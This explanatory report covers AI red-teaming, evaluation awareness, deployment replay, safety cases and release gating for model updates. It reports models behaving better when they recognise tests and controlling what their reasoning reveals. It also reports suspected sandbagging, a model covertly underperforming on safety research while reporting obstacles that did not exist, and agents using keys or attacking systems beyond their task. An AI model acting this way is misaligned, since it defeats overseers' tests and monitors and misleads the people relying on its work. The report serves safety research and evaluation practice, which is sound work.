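The largest developers already do some of what Anthropic recommends. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers that adapt during a conversation and with simulated users in extended conversations about self-harm and emotional dependence. So Anthropic's criticism applies most strongly to fixed public benchmarks and the companies that rely on them. Even in the better tests, a model plays the user, and real users may escalate in ways that a model would not.

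Other harms occur without an attacker, so a team looking only for jailbreaks would miss them. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When the models also had written rules about when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

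During internal testing, OpenAI also noticed its agents communicating with other agents that worked for the same user in Codex, its coding tool. It admits that none of the measurements it published for GPT-6 Astra covers this behavior. A developer can add a harm to the scope once someone has noticed it, but each addition leaves less time to test the others.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results overstate how well it will behave in use.

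A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as Anthropic found in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model openly challenged its evaluators or refused to answer in about 13% of alignment tests, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic's researchers found the internal activity associated with suspicious or artificial material and suppressed it while the model ran. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement.

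In January 2026 Apollo tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no extreme misalignment, but the models showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think the results provided much evidence, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra eight months later.

| Test | Model | Share of runs in which the model voiced awareness |
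|---|---|---|
| Apollo's alignment tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's alignment tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

These rates depend heavily on how artificial a test looks, so they are comparable only within the same test. In both tests, the newer model's output mentioned being tested more often.

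A simple model gives a sense of how far this distorts a result. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves at a rate *m* in the other runs, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × m

If a model misbehaves only in runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and testers see misbehaviour in 1% of all runs when it recognised half of them, the rate in the unrecognised runs is 2%. A factor of two would rarely change a release decision. But to correct the observed rate, testers need *a*, the true share of runs the model recognised, and they can count only the runs in which it mentions the test in its chain of thought. As *a* approaches 1, the observed rate falls to zero whatever the model does in use.

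Models are also getting better at controlling what appears in their written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports an OpenAI test in which researchers told models to make specific changes to their reasoning. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can hide a thought on request may not do so unasked, but testers still can't assume it suspected nothing just because its reasoning mentions no suspicion. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to conceal their awareness better.

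OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi thinks the newer model may have deliberately underperformed on some biology tests, since its scores barely improved and some fell. But OpenAI had also changed which high-risk requests the model refuses, and refusals can lower test scores too. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

There are two good replies to these concerns. First, Anthropic suspects that recognising a test mainly reminds the model of its ethical principles, which would be less worrying than a wish to fool the evaluator. The company still calls the effect a problem, because developers want the model to remember its principles outside tests too. Second, test awareness can make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its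 surroundings might be fake, and sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. If it attacked those targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute is investigating, and notes that in earlier security incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

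### Alarming text and added capability

Most tests for misuse grade what a model writes. What matters for safety is *uplift*, the increase in what a person can achieve with the model compared with the other resources that person already has:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Suppose a novice with textbooks and a search engine completes a dangerous laboratory step 10% of the time. One model writes pages of alarming instructions, most of them vague or wrong, and raises the rate to 12%. A second model refuses every alarming request but answers ordinary questions about why an experiment keeps failing, and raises the rate to 40%. A test that counts harmful replies would fail the first model and pass the second, although the second raises the success rate by fifteen times as much. Attackers can exploit this by dividing a task into harmless-looking questions, one of the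 five strategies behind most of the successful conversations in Cisco's study.

Tests also commonly overstate risk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that developers' biology tests are not strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons. One reason is that the tests don't measure physical obstacles, and someone who knows every step of a procedure may still fail in the lab. The researchers nevertheless think the danger is plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in adopting its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" precautions.

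They suggest that settling the question will probably take physical uplift studies, in which people do laboratory work with and without a model's help. These studies are too slow for a developer to repeat for every update, so text-based tests remain useful as an early warning, as long as the developer doesn't report the warning as a measurement of risk.

An assurance that an older model provides little uplift may also not apply to a newer one. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

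### When two teams disagree

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both tested whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would attack systems outside their assignment, and the two tests ranked the models in opposite order. OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer on a nearby server that they were not authorised to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that server in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The institute put the models in simulated hacking exercises with an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Financial Express, GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which plants harmful code in software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

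Both results can be right. OpenAI's decoy offered one tempting shortcut, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid such shortcuts from training that penalised cheating elsewhere. The institute's scenario allowed a long campaign in which the model created false identities and won the trust of simulated programmers. A more capable model is more likely to finish such a campaign, so part of the gap may reflect skill rather than willingness.

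Small changes in wording also mattered. In one set of the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company might reasonably give more weight to the second figure if it always writes careful instructions, but not if its staff type hurried requests.

Testers also disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi, the institute placed the model at the frontier in hacking ability, while Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Such verdicts shouldn't be averaged, because a failure confirmed in one team's test stands even if another team found none. Readers deciding how much to worry about that failure should ask which team's set-up is closest to the intended use.

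### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed industry exercises and the research literature and found that organisations used the term "red-teaming" for very different activities. The exercises differed in their purpose, in what the testers attacked and in what the organisation did with the findings. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable, and that companies may do it well in private. But they think presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

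Later critics have questioned what companies conclude from their tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from June 2025, argues that developers publish strong results on dangerous capabilities but usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. This criticism is harder to dismiss than a complaint about sloppy testing, because even excellent tests may not support a company's conclusion.

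Defenders of red-teaming say it is more like a search for bugs than an exam, and that its value should be measured by how many serious faults developers repaired because of it. For example, SecureBio discovered weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI changed the model within two weeks. This defence is persuasive, but it doesn't give the executive who must approve a release a reason for confidence when the search finds nothing. It is fair to call red-teaming theatre when a company treats the fact that it held an exercise as that reason, especially if no possible finding would have delayed the launch.

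OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra card six days after release to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model will be reliable in other settings.

### Replaying real use

One partial remedy for unrealistic tests is *deployment simulation*. The developer takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and the last reply, and has the new model write its own. Graders then compare the two models on the same requests.

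OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested simulated deployment on four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers made their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they saw the outcomes, but analyzed the three earlier releases after the results were known. The simulations gave useful estimates of how often the models misbehaved after release, and these were better than estimates from tests built from deliberately difficult conversations. The GPT-5.4 predictions are stronger evidence than the three retrospective analyses, but they cover only one release.

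For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the method to agents. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the final stage of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Another model simulated the tools, because rerunning real commands on live systems would have been dangerous. A monitor then graded the severity of each run from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

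GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags are independent, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. In one flagged run, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. No attacker was involved, and a test of forbidden requests would not have included what the employee asked. Although GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags in total, it received more than its predecessor for searching for passwords and keys.

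The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, the level that indicates a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such flags is about one in 18,000. That bound applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's employees and to plans the monitor can recognise.

To check how realistic its simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one original and one simulated by GPT-6 Astra, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would have picked it half the time, so the imitation was good but detectable. GPT-6 Astra may have detected it too, since it voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI compared the models only on tasks where neither had voiced awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer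 serious flags, though those tasks could include runs where a model recognized the test without saying so.

Replay is also limited because it uses old requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card warns that production traffic drifts over time and that past conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully. A more capable model will also attract new uses. If the old model was so bad at payroll that nobody asked it to run one, replayed conversations won't show how the new model handles payroll.

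### Watching the released system

Some failures appear only in use, so developers also monitor a system after release. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Anthropic looks for misuse by people. Its latest report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. According to WHDH, Anthropic's systems refused to help write it.

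Monitoring shows how people really behave better than testing does, but the harm may already have happened by the time anyone notices. Monitoring can also miss the failure completely. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi relates that OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra working badly on safety research and reporting obstacles that did not exist, and that the company's monitors had flagged nothing in most of those sessions. The UK AI Security Institute had tested for sabotage of safety research before release and found no instances.

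Companies can address the imbalance of hours between testers and attackers by paying outsiders to report flaws, a scheme software companies call a *bug bounty*. Anyone who finds a flaw and reports it privately is paid, usually more for a more serious flaw. The bank could offer a bounty for any method that shows a customer someone else's records. Some of the 2,000 curious customers in the earlier example would then have a reason to tell the bank first. A bounty won't persuade a thief who can earn more by using the flaw, and it attracts reports mainly on the harms the company has chosen to list. The company also needs staff to sort the reports, because people who wait months for an answer learn to publish their findings elsewhere.

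### Safety cases

Each of these remedies covers something the others miss. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed combining several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer divides one claim into parts and attaches evidence to each, so that a reader can see which part is weakest.

For the bank, the main claim might be that the assistant will not show one customer another customer's records.

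| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The records tool can fetch only the signed-in customer's records | Review of the tool's code, and a repeat of the original attack with the output classifier off | Any change to the tool or to the way customers sign in |
| Other customers' details can't reach the model by another route | The recorded configuration, which has no memory shared between customers | A new memory feature |
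| Skilled attackers looked for a leak and found none after the repair | The retest and the red team's records of its 120 hours on this threat | A new method of attack |
| The bank would notice a leak and could stop it | Daily checks of the tool's log and a rehearsed rollback | A fault in the logging |

The red-team result supports only one of the four parts of the argument, and the code review probably deserves more confidence. The table also makes it easier to see that the main claim doesn't cover a thief holding a customer's unlocked phone, so nothing listed protects against that threat. A safety case can also be just for show if the company that wants to launch the system writes it and nobody independent tries to break the argument.

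A case about a model's own intentions is harder to build. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control misaligned AI, set out such an argument using a scheme from METR. Ideally, a developer would show that a model lacks the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. To assess motive, the developer estimates how likely its training was to produce a misaligned model, then updates that estimate after testing. The update is justified only if the tests would catch most misaligned models, which requires that the model can't evade detection and that training hasn't made bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

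Suppose aligned models always pass, but most misaligned models recognise the tests and behave well during them, so the tests catch only 20% of misaligned models. A clean result then reduces the odds that a model is misaligned to 80% of their previous value.

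## How does change control decide whether a model update may go live?

The safety case for the bank's assistant lists what would undermine each part of the argument, and most of the entries are changes, such as a new sign-in method or a new memory feature. Change control centres on a *gate*, the point at which a named person decides, on evidence gathered beforehand, whether a new version may replace the live one. The steps before the gate establish what is changing and what it might break, and the steps after it limit the damage if the decision was wrong.

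### Recording the system and requesting a change

The gate starts from the baseline, a versioned record of the live system. The bank's record lists every part of the assistant, when each part was last changed, and who changed it. It should also include settings that look like mere operating details.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that a model's test results can depend on whether it reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He tested whether the model declined offers to expand its own resources or role beyond what its task needed. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful and the model reasoned before answering, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct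 advice, a gap within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights did 30 points worse.

Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A company that tested this model with reasoning on and later turned it off would, by changing one setting, release a model that behaves much worse. Kaplan worked with two small models and induced the harm deliberately, so we shouldn't expect the same gap in a commercial model, but the reasoning setting belongs in the record.

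A *change request* describes the difference between the live record and the proposed one. It gives the reason for the change, the threat models it affects, the tests it needs and how to reverse it. Urgent repairs need a shorter approval process. A duty manager might approve one alone, provided that staff run the tests within a day and withdraw the repair if it fails them.

### Sorting changes by kind and by risk

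The kind of change suggests which earlier results are now in doubt.

| Kind of change | Example at the bank | What could go wrong | Least the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier replaces the model | Any behaviour may shift, including refusals | All regression tests and a new red-team exercise |
| System prompt | New wording about overdraft fees | The wording affects replies on other subjects | All regression tests |
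| Classifier threshold | The output classifier blocks fewer replies | Harmful replies that the model already produced now reach customers | Known attacks and harmless requests, on the complete system |
| Tool | The assistant can move money | A manipulated reply becomes a payment | A new threat model and a red-team exercise on the tool |
| Memory | The assistant remembers earlier chats | Text planted in one session affects a later one | Tests that run over several sessions |
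| Serving software | The supplier compresses the weights to run them faster | Small numerical differences alter some replies | A sample of regression tests on both versions |

Each of these kinds can include both low-risk and high-risk changes. Rewriting the assistant's entire greeting may be harmless, while a one-word edit that turns a read-only permission into a read-and-write one is serious. The bank should grade a change by its worst plausible outcome and how hard that outcome would be to undo. Reworded prompts are hard to grade in advance, but automated regression tests take little effort to run, so the bank can run them on every such edit and raise its grade if any result changes.

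### Regression tests

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen suite of test cases that cover the main workflows and past failures. The suite reruns automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the main document collection changes. The results are compared with the old baseline to find broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and differences in wording are ignored. For an assistant like the bank's, changes to tools, memory, classifier thresholds and the reasoning setting should also trigger a rerun.

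An overall score is a poor summary of such a suite because a model's average can rise even as it starts to fail cases that its predecessor handled. Researchers call these cases *negative flips*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether any signal could predict which cases had flipped, using six updates and six benchmarks. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, it was better to compare the probabilities that the two versions assigned. No single signal worked everywhere, so a company can't rely on rerunning only the cases that look doubtful.

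Individual cases are also a poor unit for judging regressions, since a model may fail a case once and pass it on the next attempt. *CASPER* (2026) builds on an earlier proposal to judge them on *slices*, groups of related cases on which a model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. Kaplan's preliminary run supports this approach, because his overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change after harmful fine-tuning, although two of the seven had shifted clearly.

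Testers also need to know how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan measured this with a *null test*, asking every version every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. Scores for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A team should therefore run the old and new versions side by side on the same equipment, because a difference between today's score and one saved last year may come from the server rather than the model.

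### How many prompts it takes to show "no worse than before"

Suppose the live version fails on 1% of the prompts in a slice, and the bank wants to know whether the new version fails on 2%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general formula for the number of questions such a comparison needs. When each version answers a separate set of prompts, the formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

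where n is the number of prompts per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5% (two-sided), which means that two identical versions would appear to differ in 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

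The bank needs about 2,300 prompts for each version, or 4,600 replies in all. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the doubling.

For rarer harms the number grows in inverse proportion to the rate.

| Rise in failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 2.4 million |

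When the old rate p is small, detecting that it has doubled takes about 24/p prompts on each version. That is about eight times as many as it takes to show that a rate is below p, since the 3/n bound for a clean result implies that 3/p prompts are enough for that.

Testing with harder prompts takes far fewer attempts. If a set of known attacks succeeds 20% of the time on the old version, about 290 attempts per version are enough to detect a rise to 30%. This is a good reason to fill a regression suite with attacks that sometimes work. But the result describes resistance to those attacks, and the bank can't convert it into a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

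Giving both versions the same prompts also reduces the number of prompts needed, because neither version gets a harder set. In the best case, the new version fails on every prompt that the old one failed on and on an equal number of others, and about 780 prompts are enough. The reduction is usually smaller, because a model's failures are partly random. Asking each question several times reduces that randomness. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition doesn't show how the model handles questions outside the set, however.

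Other considerations increase the number of questions needed. Miller found that the uncertainty of one reading test was three times what the usual calculation suggested because its questions were written in related groups. Offsetting this would take about nine times as many questions. A bank that worries more about missing a real rise than about delaying a good update might also want 90% power, which raises the requirement from 2,300 to about 3,100.

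When a comparison is too small, staff may read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Kaplan's set of harmful requests had 35 questions and could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and settings. The model refused 87% of these requests before fine-tuning on only correct medical advice, and 79% after. Other researchers have found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the drop may well be real, but 35 questions are too few to tell.

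The bank can fix this by deciding beforehand how large a rise in the failure rate it could tolerate, and approving the update only if the results rule out a larger one. Kaplan reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the difference. If each version failed on 23 of 2,300 prompts, that bound would be about half a percentage point, so the bank could tell its approver that the failure rate had probably not risen above 1.5%.

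Running many tests also produces false alarms. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a harmless update, at least one will do so 64% of the time. Staff who see an alarm on most updates soon start approving flagged updates without checking them. A better routine is to repeat a flagged test on fresh prompts and block the release only if the test flags the update again.

An *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one, can miss rare failures too, though some companies hope it will catch whatever the offline tests miss. If the old assistant states a wrong figure in 0.3% of conversations, the bank needs about 7,800 conversations per version to detect a doubling of that rate. Suppose the assistant also leaks a record in one conversation in 100,000, and an update doubles that rate. A test with 2,000 conversations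 on the new version would have about a 4% chance of including at least one leak. The results also depend on what the company measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests that relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users enjoy a harmful quality such as flattery, a bigger sample only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

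### When to red-team again, and which results can block a release

Regression tests replay only known failures, so some updates also need a fresh red-team exercise. An exercise is worthwhile when the change gives an attacker something new to work with, such as different weights, a tool or a memory, or when regression results change and nobody can explain why. The team can limit the exercise to threats that the change affects. For example, if the bank has restricted the records tool in code and replaces only the model, it can repeat the original attack on the tool and spend the rest of its time on other threats.

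Before testing begins, the organisation decides which evaluations can stop the release. A *launch-blocking* evaluation has a threshold, and a version that misses it does not go live. Staff record the result of a *tracked* evaluation, but it cannot stop the release. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives example thresholds for an assistant that writes code for companies' internal systems. More than 95% of its database code must pass its tests, all its structured output must follow the required format, and none of its code may fail a security audit.

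Absolute thresholds like the last two are less strict than they look. If a model passes all 50 tests in an audit, the 3/n bound still allows a violation rate of up to about 6%. But a model that gets the format right 99.5% of the time would miss the 100% threshold in about four out of ten runs of 100 tests, although its errors might be harmless. Chishti and colleagues say they set their thresholds by intuition, and they leave statistical calibration as an open problem.

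In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, while it used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After an update made its GPT-4o model flatter people, the company committed to blocking launches over personality and reliability too, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. This commitment is sensible but hard to apply consistently, because testers' impressions have no threshold for passing or failing. One workable rule is that any tester may object and the approver must answer the objection in writing before the release.

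Tracked results help reveal slow decline. Suppose five updates in a row each add 0.3 points to a failure rate, and the blocking test can detect only rises of one point or more. Every update passes, but together they raise the rate by 1.5 points. The bank should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed early baseline as well as with the version it replaces.

One named person should approve each update. At the bank, this is the head of digital banking, who receives the change request, the test results, how large a rise each test could have missed, the open findings and the rollback plan. If she overrides a blocking result, the record must include her reasons. A committee can advise her, but if eight people shared the decision, it might be that none of them would feel responsible for reading the results.

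### Why changes that pass separately can fail together

OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT often combine many small training adjustments that staff have tested independently. The GPT-4o update changed how the model used people's feedback, their stored memories and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

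Two training changes that each pass testing alone can cause a problem together. Suppose the main signal takes three points off a flattering reply during training, and each of two new signals adds two points. With either new signal alone, the reply scores minus one and the model learns to avoid flattery. With both, it scores plus one and the model learns to flatter. Testing each change separately would miss the problem.

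Changes outside the model's weights can interact in similar ways. For example, the bank might loosen its output classifier because the records tool can now fetch only the signed-in customer's data, which leaves the classifier little to catch. In the same month, another team might let the tool fetch both holders' details for joint accounts. The first change is safe if the tool stays restricted, and the strict classifier would have caught leaks caused by the second. If both changes go live, the assistant can read one spouse's private address to the other.

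Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since six pending changes can combine in 64 ways, counting the version with none of them. It is more practical to run the whole suite on the merged candidate and, if it fails, remove changes one at a time until the cause appears. The bank should also treat two changes as linked if they affect the same threat, and review the reasoning behind both together. The classifier team's argument depended on a fact about the tool, and a reviewer reading both requests could have seen that the other one would make it false.

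### Staged rollout and rollback

In a *staged rollout*, the organisation releases the new version to a small share of users and expands it only while agreed conditions hold. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), a public example of how a government handles this, covers federal agencies and separates the criteria they must meet from those they should meet.

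| Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|
| Release in phases | Run regression tests, and adversarial tests that attack the system |
| Verify readiness and follow change management practices | Use a *staging environment*, a test copy that mirrors the live system |
| Monitor performance, drift, safety and reliability | Define a rollout and rollback strategy |
| Test periodically after deployment | Be able to return to the last stable version if the new one fails |

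Under the explanatory notes, which are not binding unless specified, an agency can divide traffic between the old and new versions or begin with a subset of users. Its change records should include the reason for an update, and its staff should understand what automatic model updates would do in the live system and whether they can disable those updates. The agency defines critical failures in advance, and software restores the last stable version when one occurs. People analyse any other failure and decide what to do.

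The division between the two columns is odd because a phased release protects people only if the agency can stop it and move the affected users back, yet an agency can meet the standard without a rollback mechanism. A separate requirement to plan for disruptions to critical systems, with notes on backup and restoration, covers part of the gap. The Digital Transformation Agency's later addendum on AI agents kept all the existing criteria in force.

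Good stop conditions are numerical and include an estimate of how often they will be wrong. Suppose the bank's 5% stage produces 10,000 conversations a week, and software checks every figure the assistant states against the ledger. At the old rate of 0.3%, the bank expects 30 wrong figures a week, and at double that rate, 60. If the bank stops the rollout at 45, a version with the old rate would trigger a stop in fewer than one week in a hundred, and a version with the doubled rate would trigger one in about 98% of weeks. The bank stops at the first leaked record, so that condition doesn't need this calculation.

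Monitoring continues after the release reaches everyone, and someone must be on duty with the authority and the means to reverse it.

Rolling back an update can be slow even with a plan. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the model's flattery, then spent about 24 hours on a full rollback, partly to keep the service stable. A prompt edit is quick, but it is a new change to an already faulty system, so it needs to be recorded and tested separately.

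Rollback sometimes leaves much of the harm in place. An agent that can write to a database may have altered thousands of entries before anyone noticed, and restoring the old weights does not fix them. The old version will then treat the corrupted data as correct. To undo such changes, the bank would need a log of every write and a rehearsed way to reverse them. Users also adapt to the new version. If other companies have rebuilt their software around its output, rolling back breaks their products, and some people will have come to rely on features the old version lacks.

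Rollback is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone who downloaded them can keep running them. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch. The gate before release is therefore the only one the developer of an open-weight model controls, which justifies worst-case testing like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

### Building on another company's model

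A company that rents a model runs its own release gate, but the supplier controls some of the changes that should go through it. Chishti and colleagues cite a well-known study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and they say this happened without any version change. Kaplan, however, describes the same study as a comparison of the March and June versions. This suggests that the fall would have been silent only for customers whose requests went to a general model name that the supplier could redirect to a newer version. The measure is also strict, because a line of explanation around correct code can stop it from running.

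A customer can avoid silent updates of this kind through *version pinning*, which means requesting a specific version, often one with a date in its name. OpenAI offers both fixed names and names that move to newer versions. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" points to whichever model paying ChatGPT users currently have, and the company moved it to a newer version on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends its named models for production use and suggests "chat-latest" for trying out improvements.

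Pinning a model version reduces surprises but doesn't eliminate them, because the supplier still controls the serving software. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the service encoded images for both models. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The fix was an announced improvement, but a customer who had accepted either model on 23 September was now using a different system from the one it had tested.

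Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write *production contracts*, which set out how the model must behave in their own application, and test them by risk category before adopting an update. They tried this by hand with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. The models' database and authentication code stayed stable across versions, but their structured output was less reliable. One newer model wrapped its output in extra material and another returned errors too early, either of which would break a program that expects a fixed format.

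They also report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggest that the supplier had silently changed its infrastructure. That evidence is weak because the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another elsewhere in the trial, so a single failure doesn't distinguish an update from chance. A customer who wants to detect silent changes should run a fixed set of prompts every night and first learn how much the results normally vary. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 measurements the same versions gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

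A pinned version also has an end date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but preview models sometimes get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Six months isn't certain, since OpenAI has given GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, without stating a reason. Retirement dates also differ between products. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, GPT-4o was due to leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 11 months before its shutdown date for business customers.

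Customers may have less time to test a replacement model than the notice period suggests. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. It now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement, but released that model only on 29 September, leaving customers about ten weeks to test it. Customers who had fine-tuned GPT-5 lose their versions on 11 December, and OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on 6 January 2027.

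A supplier can also retire the tools a customer uses for testing. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its evaluation service and the feature that stored customers' reusable prompts. A company that kept its acceptance tests and prompts only there would have had to move them around the same time it needed them to judge a new model. The bank should keep its regression suite, its prompts and the old model's recorded replies on its own systems.

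### The bank's forced change of model

The following is invented, but the notice period follows OpenAI's six-month rule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The supplier announces that the assistant's model will shut down on 1 December and names a replacement |
| July | Regression tests on both models |
| August | Red-team exercise, repairs and retests |
| 28 August | Approval |
| 1 September | 5% of customers |
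| 15 September | 25% |
| 1 October | All customers |
| 1 December | The old model shuts down |

The bank can't refuse this change, so it must choose among the named replacement, another supplier's model and a plain menu of account services that doesn't use a model. The change request lists all three, and staff start building the menu in June. If the only alternative to approval were an assistant that stopped working on 1 December, the approver would be under heavy pressure to approve the replacement whatever the tests found.

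In July, staff put 8,000 past questions to both the old and new models, replacing real customers with invented ones. They kept prompt revision 14 unchanged so that any difference would come from the model. The old model stated 24 wrong figures and the new one 22. But on the 600 questions about joint accounts, the old model made 2 errors and the new one made 14, because it reported half the balance to each holder. The overall totals hid this problem because the new model made fewer errors on the other questions.

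The staff write revision 15 of the prompt, which tells the model to report the full balance. They rerun the entire suite because the new wording could affect other replies, and they use 600 new joint-account questions to avoid adjusting the prompt to fit the old ones. The new model makes 3 errors. Unlike the old model, it also reasons before it answers. A manager proposes turning reasoning off to shorten customers' waits. The bank tests both settings, finds more errors with reasoning off, and keeps it on. Anyone who wants to change the setting later must file a new request.

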